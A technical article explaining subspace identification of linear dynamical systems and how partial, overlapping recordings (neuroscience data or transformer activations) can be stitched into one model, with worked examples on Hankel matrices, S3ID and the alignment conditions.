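# Subspace identification of neural network dynamics from partially overlapping recordings

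## Partial recordings of a network and the idea of one shared model

Subspace identification is a method from control engineering that infers a system's hidden state from measurements of its outputs. It takes covariances between measurements at one moment and measurements a few steps later, arranges them in a large matrix, and factors that matrix into a small linear model that reproduces them. The standard method assumes that every sensor records the whole time, which is rarely possible in neuroscience. A microscope or electrode array covers a small part of a brain, so the experimenter moves it to record another part, and the resulting recordings may share many neurons, a few, or none. Nonnenmacher, Turaga and Macke (2017), in *Extracting low-dimensional dynamics from multiple large-scale neural population recordings*, adapted subspace identification to this situation with an algorithm, S3ID,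 that fits a single model to all the recordings at once.

It is an open question whether the same approach could work on a large artificial neural network, such as the transformer inside a chatbot. Recordings of such a network may be partial even though the person running it can read anything in the computer's memory. Activations take up a lot of space, many modern networks leave most of their parts idle on any given input, and the people who have the recordings don't always have the network. Someone with only partial recordings might want to combine them into one model of the whole network.

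### A small state behind many units

A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words). It passes a long vector of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to the vector. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, treat each component of this vector much as a neuroscientist treats a recorded cell, and call it a unit. The model they studied, Llama 3.1 8B, has 32 layers and 4,096 units in its residual stream. The term "unit" can also refer to any other single recorded coordinate, such as a hidden neuron inside a layer.

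Subspace identification fits a linear dynamical system, which consists of two equations:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + w(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + v(t)

Here y(t) lists the activations of all p units at step t. The vector x(t) is the latent state, which is not measured directly and has n components, with n far smaller than p. The matrix A determines how the latent state changes from one step to the next. Each row of C holds the weights that relate one unit's activation to the latent state. The terms w and v are noise. With 4,096 units and a latent state of ten numbers, C has 40,960 entries and A has 100, so nearly all of these entries describe how individual units depend on the latent state they share.

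That sharing is why incomplete recordings might suffice. Suppose one recording covers the first 2,500 units and another covers the last 2,096. They have 500 units in common, and this common set is the overlap. Each recording carries information about its own rows of C, and both carry information about A. Stitching means fitting one A and one C to the two recordings together. If it succeeds, the model predicts the covariance between unit 1 and unit 4,096, which no one ever recorded at the same time. (Machine-learning researchers also use "model stitching" for something else, joining parts of different networks into a new working network, as in the thesis *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024).)

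Fitting each recording separately and stacking the two C matrices fails because the coordinates of the latent state are arbitrary. For any invertible n × n matrix M, we can replace the state x by Mx, C by C M⁻¹, A by M A M⁻¹ and the noise w by Mw. Every prediction about the units stays the same, because C M⁻¹ times Mx is Cx, so no amount of data can favour one version over the other. For example, one fit might describe a two-dimensional latent state by a and b and the other by a + b and a − b, so the rows of C from one fit cannot be used with the state from the other.

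The problem arises even with methods that pick definite coordinates. *Comparing high-dimensional neural recordings by aligning their low-dimensional latent representations* (Dabagia, Kording and Dyer, 2022) gives the example of principal component analysis, which orders its components by how much variance each explains. When several components explain about the same amount, a small change in a few neurons can reorder them. Joining two fits therefore requires finding the M that maps one set of coordinates to the other. The natural way to find it is to use the shared units, because each has a row in both C matrices and the right M must make those rows agree.

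### What can play the part of time

The equations need a step counter t. In brain recordings, t is time. A transformer has several possible step counters, and the assumption of a fixed A fits some better than others.

Token position is probably the most natural choice. One fixes a layer and follows its units from token to token. The layer applies the same weights at every position, which makes a constant A somewhat plausible, and long documents give long series. However, each step brings in a new token from outside, and the equations above can include this input only as noise. Attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information across tokens, also gives each position direct access to all earlier ones, so the vector at one token depends on more than the vector at the previous token.

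Fernando and Guitchounts instead treat the residual stream as a system that evolves from layer to layer within one forward pass, while acknowledging that transformers have no inherent dynamics in time. They record twice per layer, before attention and before the feed-forward block, so their series is limited to 64 steps. Each step uses different weights, so using a single A for all of them is a much stronger assumption than it is across tokens.

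Training checkpoints, the copies of a network that developers save during training, provide a third time axis. Researchers can feed the same prompts to every checkpoint and follow each unit as the network learns. *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (2026) uses checkpoints in roughly this way, but it tracks the network's parameters rather than its activations.

Whichever axis one picks, estimating a covariance takes many examples, and prompts can supply them. Fernando and Guitchounts used a thousand text samples for most of their statistics and kept only the last token of each, so each prompt served as a repeated trial would in a laboratory. Repeated runs of the same network with different sampled outputs can also supply examples. But if two networks are trained from different random weights, unit 17 in one has no particular relation to unit 17 in the other, so their recordings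 share no units, even if each recording is complete. Dabagia and colleagues describe the same obstacle between individual animals, which may have no identical neurons to match.

### When recordings are partial

Storage is the obvious reason to record only some of the units. For a model with 32 layers of 4,096 units, storing one vector per layer at two bytes per number takes 32 × 4,096 × 2 = 262,144 bytes per token, or about 262 terabytes for a billion tokens. The text itself takes far less space. *Llama Scope* (2024), which describes the training of interpretability tools on the same Llama model, gives 2 bytes per token for text and about 8,000 for the activations at a single site.

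Storing 262 terabytes is a barrier for a university group or a small auditor, but hardly one for a frontier developer. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports about 17 pebibytes of activations for two models, and estimates that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again. Google DeepMind's successor project, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports about 110 petabytes, roughly four hundred times the 262 terabytes above.

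Even for the small group, a shortage of disk space creates a stitching problem only if they save space by dropping units or layers, and drop different ones on different occasions. Llama Scope avoids the archive by generating activations as needed and discarding them after use. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026), a study of sparse autoencoders (small networks that break activations into interpretable features), cuts storage by a factor of 8 to 64 by reusing a smaller set of tokens. Both methods leave every recorded token complete. One could also keep running sums of the lagged covariances instead of storing activations. At four bytes per entry, this takes about 67 megabytes per time lag for one layer of 4,096 units, and about 69 gigabytes for all 131,072 units across the 32 layers.

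Mixture-of-experts networks produce another kind of gap. Many layers in such a network contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called the router selects a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-R1 uses 8 of 256 routed experts per token in each such layer, according to *Mixture of Tunable Experts* (2025), and the others do no processing. Moonshot's model card for *Kimi K3* lists 16 selected experts out of 896, with 3,072 hidden units in each, so roughly 49,000 of a layer's 2.75 million expert units, or 1.8 percent, are active for a given token.

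In some designs, recordings overlap naturally. *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) distinguishes routed experts from shared experts, which run on every token, so their units appear in every recording. Kimi K3 has two shared experts. Two routed experts run together much less often. If Kimi K3's router chose evenly and at random, a given pair would run on the same token about three times in ten thousand. A billion tokens would still yield about 300,000 joint samples, which is plenty. Real routers choose unevenly, however. *FLAME-MoE* (2025) measured how often one expert runs given that another does. Most pairs scored low and a few were strongly coupled, with the highest score rising from 0.38 in layer 2 to 0.70 in layer 18, so some pairs will have abundant joint data while others have little.

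These gaps are also not random, which is arguably a worse difficulty. The router chooses experts from the token's hidden vector, so an expert's units are recorded only for the kind of token that the router sends to it. A covariance computed from those tokens may be wrong for the rest. In a brain recording, by contrast, the microscope's position usually has nothing to do with what the neurons are doing at that moment. Two things reduce the problem in a mixture-of-experts network. The residual stream has no gaps, because the selected experts add their output to a vector that exists for every token. And anyone with the weights can run the idle experts to see what they would have computed, although those values did not affect the network's behaviour.

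The remaining case is when different parties hold the logs, and it may be the case where stitching is most clearly necessary. For example, one company might run a model and log layers 1 to 16, while an outside evaluator logs layers 16 to 32 on different prompts, so the two sets of logs overlap only at layer 16. If either party still has the weights and the prompts, it can rerun the model and record every layer. But if the developer has deleted the checkpoint, or the prompts are confidential, only the logs are available.

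### Storing a projection instead

Anyone who controls the network in advance can avoid stitching by a simple device. Choose a random matrix P with k rows, once, and on every pass store z(t) = P y(t), that is, k random weighted sums of all the units. Substituting the second equation of the model gives

z(t) = (PC) x(t) + P v(t)

which is again a linear dynamical system, with the same latent state and the same A. Only C has changed, to PC. As long as k is at least n, a random P will almost surely preserve all n latent dimensions. Every recording now has the same k coordinates, and there is nothing to align.

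*Where Should Diffusion Enter a Language Model?* (2026) uses such a projection to compare the geometry of a model's layers. It reduces each hidden vector to 64 numbers with one fixed matrix for all layers, then estimates covariances from the result. It reports that its ranking of layers holds up in larger projections and in the full space. At 64 numbers per layer, the billion-token archive shrinks from 262 terabytes to about 4. Instead of exchanging the matrix, separate parties could share a single number, a random seed, and generate the matrix from it row by row, as Spectral Edge Dynamics does for its projection.

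The usual guarantee for how large k must be is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which bounds how far random projection distorts the geometry of a set of points. *Compression Barriers for Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) proves a version in which the projection preserves all inner products among N vectors of length at most one to within ε, with high probability, if k is at least 12 ln N / (ε² − ε³). For a billion vectors and ε = 0.1, k must be at least about 27,600. This is several times more than the 4,096 units of a layer, so the guarantee is useless for a single layer. But it covers every pair among a billion points, which is far more than a model with a few latent dimensions requires. Using only ten vectors at a time, each with more than a hundred million entries, Spectral Edge Dynamics measured average errors of 6 to 7 percent at k = 100 and about 3 percent at k = 500.

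Projection has drawbacks. If noise is independent across units, estimating the latent state from 64 sums instead of all 4,096 units increases the error variance by a factor of about 64, because there are fewer measurements to average the noise over. The projection also hides individual units, unless one separately keeps each unit's covariance with z. It has to be in place before the recording starts, so it can't be applied to old logs.

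No instrument records a random weighted sum of every neuron in a brain. Dabagia and colleagues note that experimenters generally cannot choose which cells they record. Newer optical methods allow some choice, but only of which subset to record. Stitching was invented for researchers with no alternative to partial recordings, but many who study artificial networks can measure these weighted sums instead.

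### Three standards of success

A method can work by quite different standards. The weakest is covariance recovery, meaning that the model correctly predicts correlations between units that no one recorded together. Nonnenmacher and colleagues judge their method mainly by this standard, which would be enough for someone who wants to fill in the missing half of a log.

Spectral recovery means recovering the true eigenvalues of A. These do not depend on the choice of latent coordinates, since A and M A M⁻¹ have the same eigenvalues, and they determine how long a disturbance lasts and whether it oscillates. An eigenvalue λ between 0 and 1 gives a decay with a time constant of −1/ln λ steps. A model can match the covariances well at short lags and still get this time constant wrong. For example, the correlation of a latent component with itself one step later is 0.95 if λ = 0.95 and 0.99 if λ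 = 0.99. This difference would barely show in a scatter plot of predicted against true covariances, but the time constants are about 19 and 99 steps.

Mechanism recovery is the strongest standard. It requires a model to have the true fixed points (states at which the system comes to rest) and the true flow around them, and to predict correctly the effects of interventions, such as overwriting part of the network's internal state. A model could pass both of the other tests and still fail this one, because covariances are measured by observing a system without disturbing it. Dabagia and colleagues raise this concern about latent variables in general, noting that it is often unclear whether they are part of how a circuit works or only a concise description of its activity. Using a stitched model to steer a network, or to certify that the network is safe, requires mechanism recovery.

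### The closest existing study

No one appears to have published a study that stitches partial recordings of a trained artificial network into one dynamical model. Nonnenmacher and colleagues tested S3ID on a simulation of 1,250 spiking neurons, an untrained model of brain tissue. *DMDIntel* (2026) applies a related method, also based on a Hankel matrix of delayed copies of the data, to the hidden states of language models, but no units are missing from its data.

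The nearest direct attempt is older and simpler. In *Reverse engineering neural networks from many partial recordings*, Arani, Triantafillou and Kording (2019) trained two small networks to recognise handwritten digits, one with four hidden layers of 128 units and one with seven hidden layers of 128 to 512 units. To mimic neuroscience experiments, they typically made ten recordings, each covering a random subset of the units in one hidden layer and all ten output units. They merged the recordings, filled each gap with the missing unit's average value, and trained a new network to predict the outputs from the hidden units.

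This crude procedure worked surprisingly well. When each recording covered about 20 percent of a layer, the error was nearly as low as with the whole layer, even though the total number of recorded values stayed about the same. One small subset was not enough, but many small subsets together could substitute for a large one. Filling gaps with averages also beat Soft-Impute, which fills them by assuming that the full data table has a simple low-dimensional structure. That assumption is similar to the one behind a latent state, so the result is a mild reason for caution about stitching. However, Soft-Impute does not use the order of the data in time, which subspace identification relies on heavily.

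Arani and colleagues caution that digit recognition is an easy task and may have produced unusually redundant networks. When they tried the same analysis on 172 neurons from a monkey's motor cortex, predictions of hand movement kept improving as they added neurons, with no sign of levelling off. Every recording in their digit experiment also included the same ten output units, which is more overlap than separate logs would usually have. The experiment did not test any of the three standards. They scored predictions of the network's output, not the covariances between units from different recordings, and they used still images and analysed one layer at a time, so there was no sequence from which to recover an eigenvalue or a flow.

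## How subspace identification works on a complete recording

When a recording covers every unit at every step, subspace identification can recover A, C and n by a fixed sequence of matrix operations, with no starting guess or iterative search. The mathematics goes back to Leopold Kronecker, who showed in the nineteenth century that a power series equals a ratio of two polynomials exactly when a certain infinite matrix of its coefficients has finite rank (a finite number of independent rows). In the 1960s the control theorists Ho and Kalman filled the same kind of matrix with a system's responses to a brief pulse and extracted a linear model from it. Others later replaced the pulse responses with covariances so that the method would also work on systems that nobody can deliberately disturb. The modern versions date from around 1990 and start from the raw recording. The best known is N4SID,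 published by Van Overschee and De Moor in 1994.

### From lagged covariances to a model

Let Λ(s) be the p × p matrix of covariances between every unit at step t + s and every unit at step t, and let Π₀ be the covariance matrix of the latent state. Over s steps, the model multiplies the latent state by A^s and adds noise that is unrelated to the starting state. Measurement noise at one step is also unrelated to measurement noise at another. Only the latent part remains:

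Λ(s) = C A^s Π₀ Cᵀ, for s of 1 or more

At lag zero each unit's own noise variance would be added to this, which is why the method leaves lag zero out.

The next step is to arrange these matrices as blocks of a larger one, the Hankel matrix H. The block in row k and column l is Λ(k + l − 1), so the first block row reads Λ(1), Λ(2), Λ(3), the next reads Λ(2), Λ(3), Λ(4), and so on. Each block splits into two factors:

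Λ(k + l − 1) = [C A^(k−1)] [A^l Π₀ Cᵀ]

Because the left factor depends only on the row and the right factor only on the column, the whole matrix is a product, H = O Q. O stacks C, CA, CA² and so on vertically, and Q places AΠ₀Cᵀ, A²Π₀Cᵀ and so on side by side. Engineers call Q the controllability matrix and O the observability matrix, because O maps a latent state to the activity expected over the next few steps. O has n columns and Q has n rows, so the rank of H cannot exceed n, no matter how many units the recording covers. The rank is exactly n if the units' expected activity over enough steps determines the whole latent state and every latent direction contributes to the lagged covariances.

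A singular value decomposition writes H as U S Vᵀ, where U and V have orthonormal columns and S is a diagonal matrix of singular values, which measure how much each direction contributes. With perfect covariances, exactly n singular values are above zero. The method keeps only those n values and the matching columns of U and V, then uses U S^(1/2) as the estimate of O. This estimate differs from the true O only by an invertible matrix factor M. Every latent model has this harmless ambiguity in its coordinates.

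The top p rows of O are C. Each block row of O equals the one above it times A. So if O↑ is O without its last block row and O↓ is O without its first, then O↑ A = O↓, and ordinary least squares gives A.

For one layer of 4,096 units and ten lags in each direction, H has 40,960 rows and 40,960 columns and takes up about 6.7 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. For all 131,072 units of a 32-layer model, H would take up about 6.9 terabytes, so one would have to compress the activations first, for example with a random projection.

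N4SID and related methods don't compute the covariances explicitly. The version analysed in *Finite Sample Analysis of Subspace Identification for Stochastic Systems* (Sun, Hu and Wang, 2025) regresses a window of future outputs on a window of past outputs, then factors the matrix of regression coefficients, which also has rank n in theory. Sun (2024) explains in *Non-asymptotic Error Analysis of Subspace Identification for Deterministic Systems* that N4SID and two other common variants, MOESP and CVA, follow the same steps and differ mainly in how they weight the matrix before decomposing it.

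A simpler variant puts raw windows of data side by side as the columns of a matrix and decomposes that matrix. Hines, Spillard and Martin (2025), in *TimeCluster with PCA is Equivalent to Subspace Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems*, prove that this is the same calculation as principal component analysis on sliding windows. It is convenient, but raw windows include lag zero, so measurement noise affects the result. When they compared the two methods on a simulated system with an external input, N4SID gave a much cleaner latent trajectory.

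The main alternative is expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating the latent states and updating the parameters, and can get stuck at a poor solution. Subspace estimates avoid this problem and converge on the truth as data accumulate. But they are typically less accurate than EM estimates, according to Stone, Sagiv and colleagues (2023) in *Spectral learning of Bernoulli linear dynamical systems models*, so they often serve as the starting point for EM.

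### An example with one unit

Suppose we record a single unit that loads equally on two independent latent components, each with variance 1. Their eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.5. The unit's autocovariance at lag s is then 0.9^s + 0.5^s, which gives 1.4, 1.06, 0.854 and 0.7186 at lags 1 to 4. The Hankel matrix H has the rows

(1.4, 1.06) and (1.06, 0.854)

and the copy shifted by one lag, H⁺, has the rows

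(1.06, 0.854) and (0.854, 0.7186)

Since H = O Q and H⁺ = O A Q, the matrix H⁻¹H⁺ equals Q⁻¹A Q, which has the same eigenvalues as A. (H is small and invertible here, so we can skip the singular value decomposition.) The eigenvalues are the solutions of det(H⁺ − λH) = 0, which works out as

0.072 λ² − 0.1008 λ + 0.0324 = 0

The solutions are exactly 0.9 and 0.5. Four covariances of one unit have revealed two latent components.

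Raising the lag-1 value by 1 percent, to 1.414, with the other values unchanged, gives the equation 0.08396 λ² − 0.11086 λ + 0.0324 = 0, whose solutions are about 0.884 and 0.437. The smaller eigenvalue falls by almost 13 percent. Lowering the lag-1 value by 1 percent instead gives 0.933 and 0.579, which lengthens the slow component's time constant from 9.5 steps to 14.3. If the lag-1 value is 1.9 percent too low, the larger eigenvalue reaches 1 and the slow component never decays.

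This sensitivity is called ill-conditioning, and it arises because one singular value of H (0.032) is much smaller than the other (2.22). Over two steps, one component follows the pattern 1, 0.9 and the other follows 1, 0.5. These patterns are similar, so most of H reflects what they have in common, and only the small singular value reflects how they differ. An error of 0.014 is less than 1 percent of the large singular value but more than 40 percent of the small one.

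Estimating a covariance to within 1 percent also takes a long recording. For a Gaussian process with these covariances and no measurement noise, the usual large-sample formula gives the lag-1 estimate a standard error of about 5.6/√T after T steps, so reaching 1 percent takes roughly 160,000 steps. Changing one value alone may overstate the effect of estimation error, though, because errors at neighbouring lags tend to be correlated, and multiplying all four values by the same factor leaves the eigenvalues unchanged.

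### How much data the estimates need

For many short recordings of a system without inputs, Sun and colleagues prove that the errors in A and C shrink at least as fast as 1/√N, ignoring logarithmic factors, where N is the number of recordings. For the eigenvalues they guarantee only N^(−1/(2n)), where n is the number of latent dimensions. With ten latent dimensions, halving the guaranteed error in the eigenvalues takes about a million times as many recordings, compared with four times as many for A. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Finite Sample Analysis of System Poles for Ho-Kalman Algorithm*, obtain the same exponent for the eigenvalues from a single long recording with measured inputs, with the length of the recording in place of N.

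These are worst-case guarantees, and actual errors may fall much faster. The worst case arises when eigenvalues coincide. For example, a matrix with rows (0.9, 1) and (0, 0.9) has the eigenvalue 0.9 twice. Changing the 0 to 0.0001 moves the eigenvalues to 0.89 and 0.91, a shift a hundred times larger than the change. When the eigenvalues are well apart, a small enough error in A shifts them by a proportional amount, so their errors should eventually fall as 1/√N too, though N may have to be large. In a simulation by Sun and colleagues of two masses connected by springs, with four latent dimensions and two outputs, the eigenvalue error fell more slowly than the error in the Hankel matrix as N rose from 500 to 5,000.

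Recording few units makes the problem much harder. If the eigenvalues are real and few units are recorded relative to the number of latent dimensions, some singular values of O must be tiny, whatever the system's parameters are. Sun proves a minimum for O's condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value, which limits how far a relative error can grow. For one unit followed for n steps, this minimum is about 7 for ten latent dimensions, 100 for twenty and 11,000 for forty.

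For a full transformer layer with 4,096 units and a few dozen latent dimensions, the formula imposes no practical limit. But having plenty of units doesn't guarantee a well-conditioned problem. Sun drew 10,000 random systems at each size, with as many units as latent dimensions, and the condition number tended to rise with n. The ratio of latent dimensions to units matters again when two recordings share only a few units, because the alignment has to rely on those.

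A better algorithm would not remove the difficulty. In *Finite Sample Analysis of MIMO Systems Identification*, Sun, Li and Mo (2023) use the Cramér–Rao bound, which limits the precision of any unbiased estimator. They show that, for real eigenvalues and inputs of limited energy, the data required grow faster than any power of the ratio between n and the product of the numbers of inputs and outputs. This holds even if the analyst already knows how the inputs and outputs connect to the latent state.

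They also simulated heat spreading across a plate with four heat sources and one sensor. This system has only three latent dimensions that the sensor can detect, yet two standard algorithms still had eigenvalue errors above 0.3 after 10,000 recordings. The paper calls this no better than guessing zero for every eigenvalue. That seems too harsh if the errors were close to 0.3, since guessing zero would miss the largest eigenvalue by 0.85, but the result is poor for such a small system.

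Using few lags of past data leaves out useful history, while using many adds coefficients to estimate. In simulations with 500 to 2,500 samples, *Finite Sample Analysis of Open-loop Subspace Identification Methods* (2025) found a best number of lags, which tended to increase with the number of samples.

### Choosing the number of latent dimensions

In theory, n is the number of nonzero singular values of the Hankel matrix. In practice, noise makes all of them nonzero, so the usual approach is to plot them in descending order and look for a sharp drop. When the signal is weak relative to the noise, there is no clear drop, as *Model Order Estimation for A Sum of Complex Exponentials* (2021) points out. A real network may also have many latent components of gradually decreasing strength, in which case the singular values would decline without a sharp drop even if the covariances were perfect.

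A clear gap between singular values can also suggest too low an n. In the one-unit example the singular values are 2.22 and 0.032, so most people would choose n = 1. The algorithm then returns a single eigenvalue of about 0.775, which belongs to neither component. The one-dimensional model reproduces the covariances at lags 1 to 3 to within 2.5 percent, but at lag 10 it predicts 0.14 when the true value is 0.35. Setting n too low can therefore make the recovered eigenvalues badly wrong while barely affecting the fit at short lags.

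Several formal rules can replace choosing n by eye. *Automated Modal Parameter Estimation Using Correlation Analysis and Bootstrap Sampling* (2017) picks the n that gives the lowest sum of the squared first discarded singular value and a penalty for the number of parameters. Without inputs, each extra latent dimension counts as two parameters per unit, or 8,192 for a layer of 4,096 units. *Robust Bayesian Subspace Identification for Small Data Sets* (2022) compared several rules in 3,000 simulated runs with scarce data. Compared with an automated imitation of choosing by eye, the average error was 3.8 times as large for a rule with a fixed cut-off halfway between the largest and smallest singular values on a logarithmic scale, and about three quarters as large for methods that shrink the singular values.

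One can also give up on finding a true n. *Nonparametric Finite Time LTI System Identification* (2019) lets the Hankel matrix grow with the amount of data and shows that one can always learn a simpler approximation of the system. This is probably the right approach for a transformer, which has no obvious true n. However, the approximation's eigenvalues may differ from the network's, as the value of 0.775 illustrates.

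### What the method assumes

The derivation requires the system to be linear, with the same A and C at every step. Any recording has lagged covariances, so the algorithm always returns some A and C, and it cannot by itself detect when these assumptions are false. Methods that use delayed copies of the data can represent some nonlinear systems, and other models allow A to vary from layer to layer, but both need separate treatment.

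The system must also be stationary, meaning that the covariance between two steps depends only on the lag between them. The start of a document could easily violate this, because the first few tokens have little or no context and later tokens have a lot.

External inputs must be either measured or white, meaning uncorrelated from one step to the next. Suppose a latent component with eigenvalue 0.5 receives an input that decays with eigenvalue 0.8. Together they form a larger linear system with both eigenvalues, and the lagged covariances are not enough to determine which one belongs to the network. This problem is serious for recordings across tokens because text has plenty of structure from token to token. N4SID and MOESP can remove the contribution of a measured input before estimating A. The tokens are usually known, but it is difficult to turn them into an input that acts linearly on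 the latent state.

Finally, something has to excite every latent component, because a component that stays at zero throughout the recording does not affect the covariances. In a system without inputs, only noise can excite the components. *Finite Sample Analysis of Stochastic System Identification* (2019) observes that noise therefore both helps and obstructs identification. More noise moves the latent state more, but it also makes the regression less precise.

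### Many short records in place of a long one

A transformer produces a separate recording for each prompt, but subspace identification doesn't need an unbroken series. Each column of the data matrix is a short window, and neighbouring columns need not come from neighbouring times. Holcomb and Bitmead (2017), in *Subspace Identification with Multiple Data Records*, show that one can fill the columns with windows from separate records, each with its own unknown starting state, and recover A and C by the same steps as before. Windows of n + 1 steps are long enough if the data are free of noise. Their test for excitation is that the combined matrix of inputs and outputs must have rank equal to the number of inputs times the window length, plus n.

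In a noise-free example with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.8, eleven pairs of input and output values from three separate records were enough to recover the system. A single record would have needed seven pairs. Each additional record requires two more because its starting state has two unknown numbers.

Their second test used hourly data from an industrial gas turbine, with gaps wherever the machine had shut down. A model fitted to two records together predicted temperature in a third record with about 17 percent less error than a model fitted to either one alone. For shaft speed, its error was only about 1 percent lower than that of the better single-record model. When they added another record to the fit, the model became unstable, with eigenvalues outside the unit circle, and they left that model out of the comparison.

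The procedure is even simpler with covariances. The covariance at lag s is estimated by averaging the products of activations s steps apart over all prompts, using only pairs from the same prompt. A thousand prompts of 200 tokens supply 199,000 pairs at lag 1 and 190,000 at lag 10. But very short records are a poor substitute for long ones. In the 2023 analysis by Sun and colleagues, the minimum amount of data grows much faster with the number of latent dimensions when the records are as short as possible than when there is a single long record.

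Prompts can also differ from each other in ways that gas turbine records may not. If some units have activations that are higher by a constant amount in prompts about law than in prompts about cooking, this difference adds the same amount to the covariance at every lag, just as a latent component with an eigenvalue of 1 would. Subtracting each prompt's average removes the difference, but in a short prompt it also removes part of any real component that changes slowly.

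## When partial recordings can be joined

Estimating the covariance between two units requires a recording that contains both, so partial recordings can leave entries of the lagged covariance matrices empty. In the earlier example of a layer of 4,096 units, suppose one recording covers the first 2,500 and another covers the last 2,096, with 500 in common. Each recording fills a square block of Λ(s). No recording pairs the 2,000 units found only in the first with the 1,596 found only in the second, which leaves 2 × 2,000 × 1,596 entries empty, or 38 percent of the matrix. The same entries are missing at every lag, so every block of the Hankel matrix is incomplete, and longer recordings of the same units don't fill the gaps.

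A singular value decomposition needs a number in every entry, and filling the holes with zeros gives the wrong answer. Suppose there are two uncorrelated latent components, each with variance 1 and with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5, so that A = diag(0.9, 0.5) and Π₀ = I. Three units load on them with weights (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Recording one covers units 1 and 2, and recording two covers units 2 and 3. Leaving private noise aside, the covariance matrix at lag zero has the rows

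(1, 1, ?), (1, 2, 0) and (?, 0, 2)

The true value of the missing covariance between units 1 and 3 is 1 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 1. With that value the matrix has rank 2, as it should with two latent components. Filling in zero instead raises the rank to 3, and the decomposition gives an extra component that doesn't exist.

Engineers who measure vibrations in bridges and buildings long ago found a way to avoid the missing entries. They have few sensors, so they leave some in place as references and move the others between recordings. In *In-operation subspace-based covariance-driven structural identification*, Mével, Basseville and colleagues build a smaller Hankel matrix that has rows for all the sensors but columns only for the references. Every recording includes the references, so every entry of this matrix is available and the ordinary decomposition works. The method requires some units to be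 present in every recording, so it cannot be used when recordings overlap only in a chain, the first with the second and the second with the third.

### Fitting only the covariances that exist

S3ID avoids the decomposition altogether. Nonnenmacher and colleagues look for the model whose covariances come closest to the observed ones, and they leave the empty entries out of the comparison. Let Π_s be the covariance between the latent state at step t + s and the latent state at step t. The model then predicts

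Λ(s) = C Π_s Cᵀ, with R added when s = 0

where R is a diagonal matrix that holds each unit's private noise variance. For activations with mean zero, the estimate from the data is

Λ̂(s)_ij = Σ_t y_i(t+s) y_j(t) / (T_ij − 1)

The sum runs over the T_ij steps for which a recording contains both unit i at step t + s and unit j at step t. The loss to minimise is

L = ½ Σ_s r_s Σ_ij [Λ(s)_ij − Λ̂(s)_ij]²

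where r_s is a weight for each lag and the inner sum covers only pairs with at least two joint samples at that lag. A pair that no one recorded together has no term in L. The fitted model still predicts its covariance, because each of the two units has a row in C that its covariances with other units have determined.

Even the observed covariances may be too numerous to store, so S3ID never computes the whole of Λ(s). The gradient of L depends on the data only through sums of products y(t+s) y(t)ᵀ, so a few randomly chosen steps give an unbiased estimate of it. Apart from a division by the number of joint samples, one pair of steps contributes the following to the gradient for Π_s:

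Cᵀ [C Π_s Cᵀ − y(t+s) y(t)ᵀ] C = G Π_s G − [Cᵀ y(t+s)] [Cᵀ y(t)]ᵀ

Here C contains only the rows of the units present in that recording, and G = CᵀC. The left side has a matrix with a row and a column for every unit, while the right side has only n × n matrices and vectors of n numbers. The gradient for C can be rearranged similarly, so memory and computing time grow in proportion to the number of units instead of its square. Dividing by the number of joint samples gives a pair from a short recording the same weight as a pair from a long one.

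The algorithm has two versions. The linear version sets Π_s = A^s Π₀ and adjusts A, Π₀, C and R. With ten latent dimensions, A and Π₀ together have 200 entries, regardless of the number of lags. The other version treats every Π_s as a free n × n matrix, which gives 4,000 entries for 40 lags, about a tenth as many as C has for a layer of 4,096 units. Nonnenmacher and colleagues call this version nonlinear S3ID because the latent state may follow any rule, although each unit must still depend linearly on that state.

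The free version has no A, so it gives no eigenvalues and makes no predictions beyond the longest lag in the fit. It can achieve covariance recovery, but spectral recovery requires the linear version or a separate step that fits an A to the estimated Π_s.

Unlike ordinary subspace identification, both versions need an iterative search, because L is a fourth-degree polynomial in the entries of C. The search could stop at a poor local minimum.

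EM can also skip missing data, and it was used first. Turaga, Buesing and colleagues used it to introduce stitching to neuroscience in *Inferring neural population dynamics from multiple partial recordings*. In their model, the latent state is the activity of all the neurons, and each recording observes some of its entries. The matrix A therefore has a row and a column for every unit, which makes 16.8 million entries for a layer of 4,096 units.

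Nonnenmacher and colleagues wrote a version of EM with a small latent state. It estimates the state at each step from whichever units were recorded, then updates each unit's row of C by regression over only the steps that include that unit. The update for A is the same as with complete data. In their simulations, EM converged slowly when the overlap was small and often got stuck. They suspect this is because each recording has its own solution in its own coordinates, which are hard for EM to reconcile. They recommend running S3ID first and using EM to refine the result.

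### Aligning separate fits

One can also fit each recording separately and then look for the matrix M that maps one set of latent coordinates to the other. Bishop and Yu, in *Deterministic Symmetric Positive Semidefinite Matrix Completion*, work out when this succeeds using only lag-zero covariances. They factor each recording's covariance matrix as CCᵀ, which means choosing coordinates in which Π₀ = I. For any orthogonal matrix W (a rotation or reflection), CW gives the same covariances as C, so each recording's C is known only up to its own W. Their algorithm uses a standard formula to find the W that best matches the second recording's rows for the shared units to the first's. It then applies this W to the second recording's other rows and continues with the next recording.

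With exact covariances, partial recordings can be joined under three conditions. Every unit must appear in some recording. It must be possible to order the recordings so that each one after the first shares at least n units with the earlier ones combined. The covariance matrix of those shared units must have rank n. For two recordings, Bishop and Yu prove that no method can recover the missing covariances from the same entries under weaker conditions. They simulated 55 units with minimum overlaps from 0 to 54, and recovery failed exactly when the number of latent dimensions exceeded the overlap.

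We need o to be at least n because o independent shared rows fix only o of the n latent directions. If o is smaller than n, we can rotate or reflect the remaining n − o directions in recording two's rows without changing the shared rows or any observed covariance, although the covariances between recordings do change. This leaves three free angles when n − o is 3, but only a reflection when n − o is 1.

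The three-unit example has n = 2 and o = 1, so a reflection remains undetermined. In recording one's coordinates, unit 2 has the row (1, 1). Let unit 3 have the row (a, b). Its covariance with unit 2 is zero, so a + b = 0. Its variance without the private noise is 2, so a² + b² = 2. The solutions are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The covariance between units 1 and 3 equals a, so it could be +1 or −1, and we could not determine the sign from more data at lag zero.

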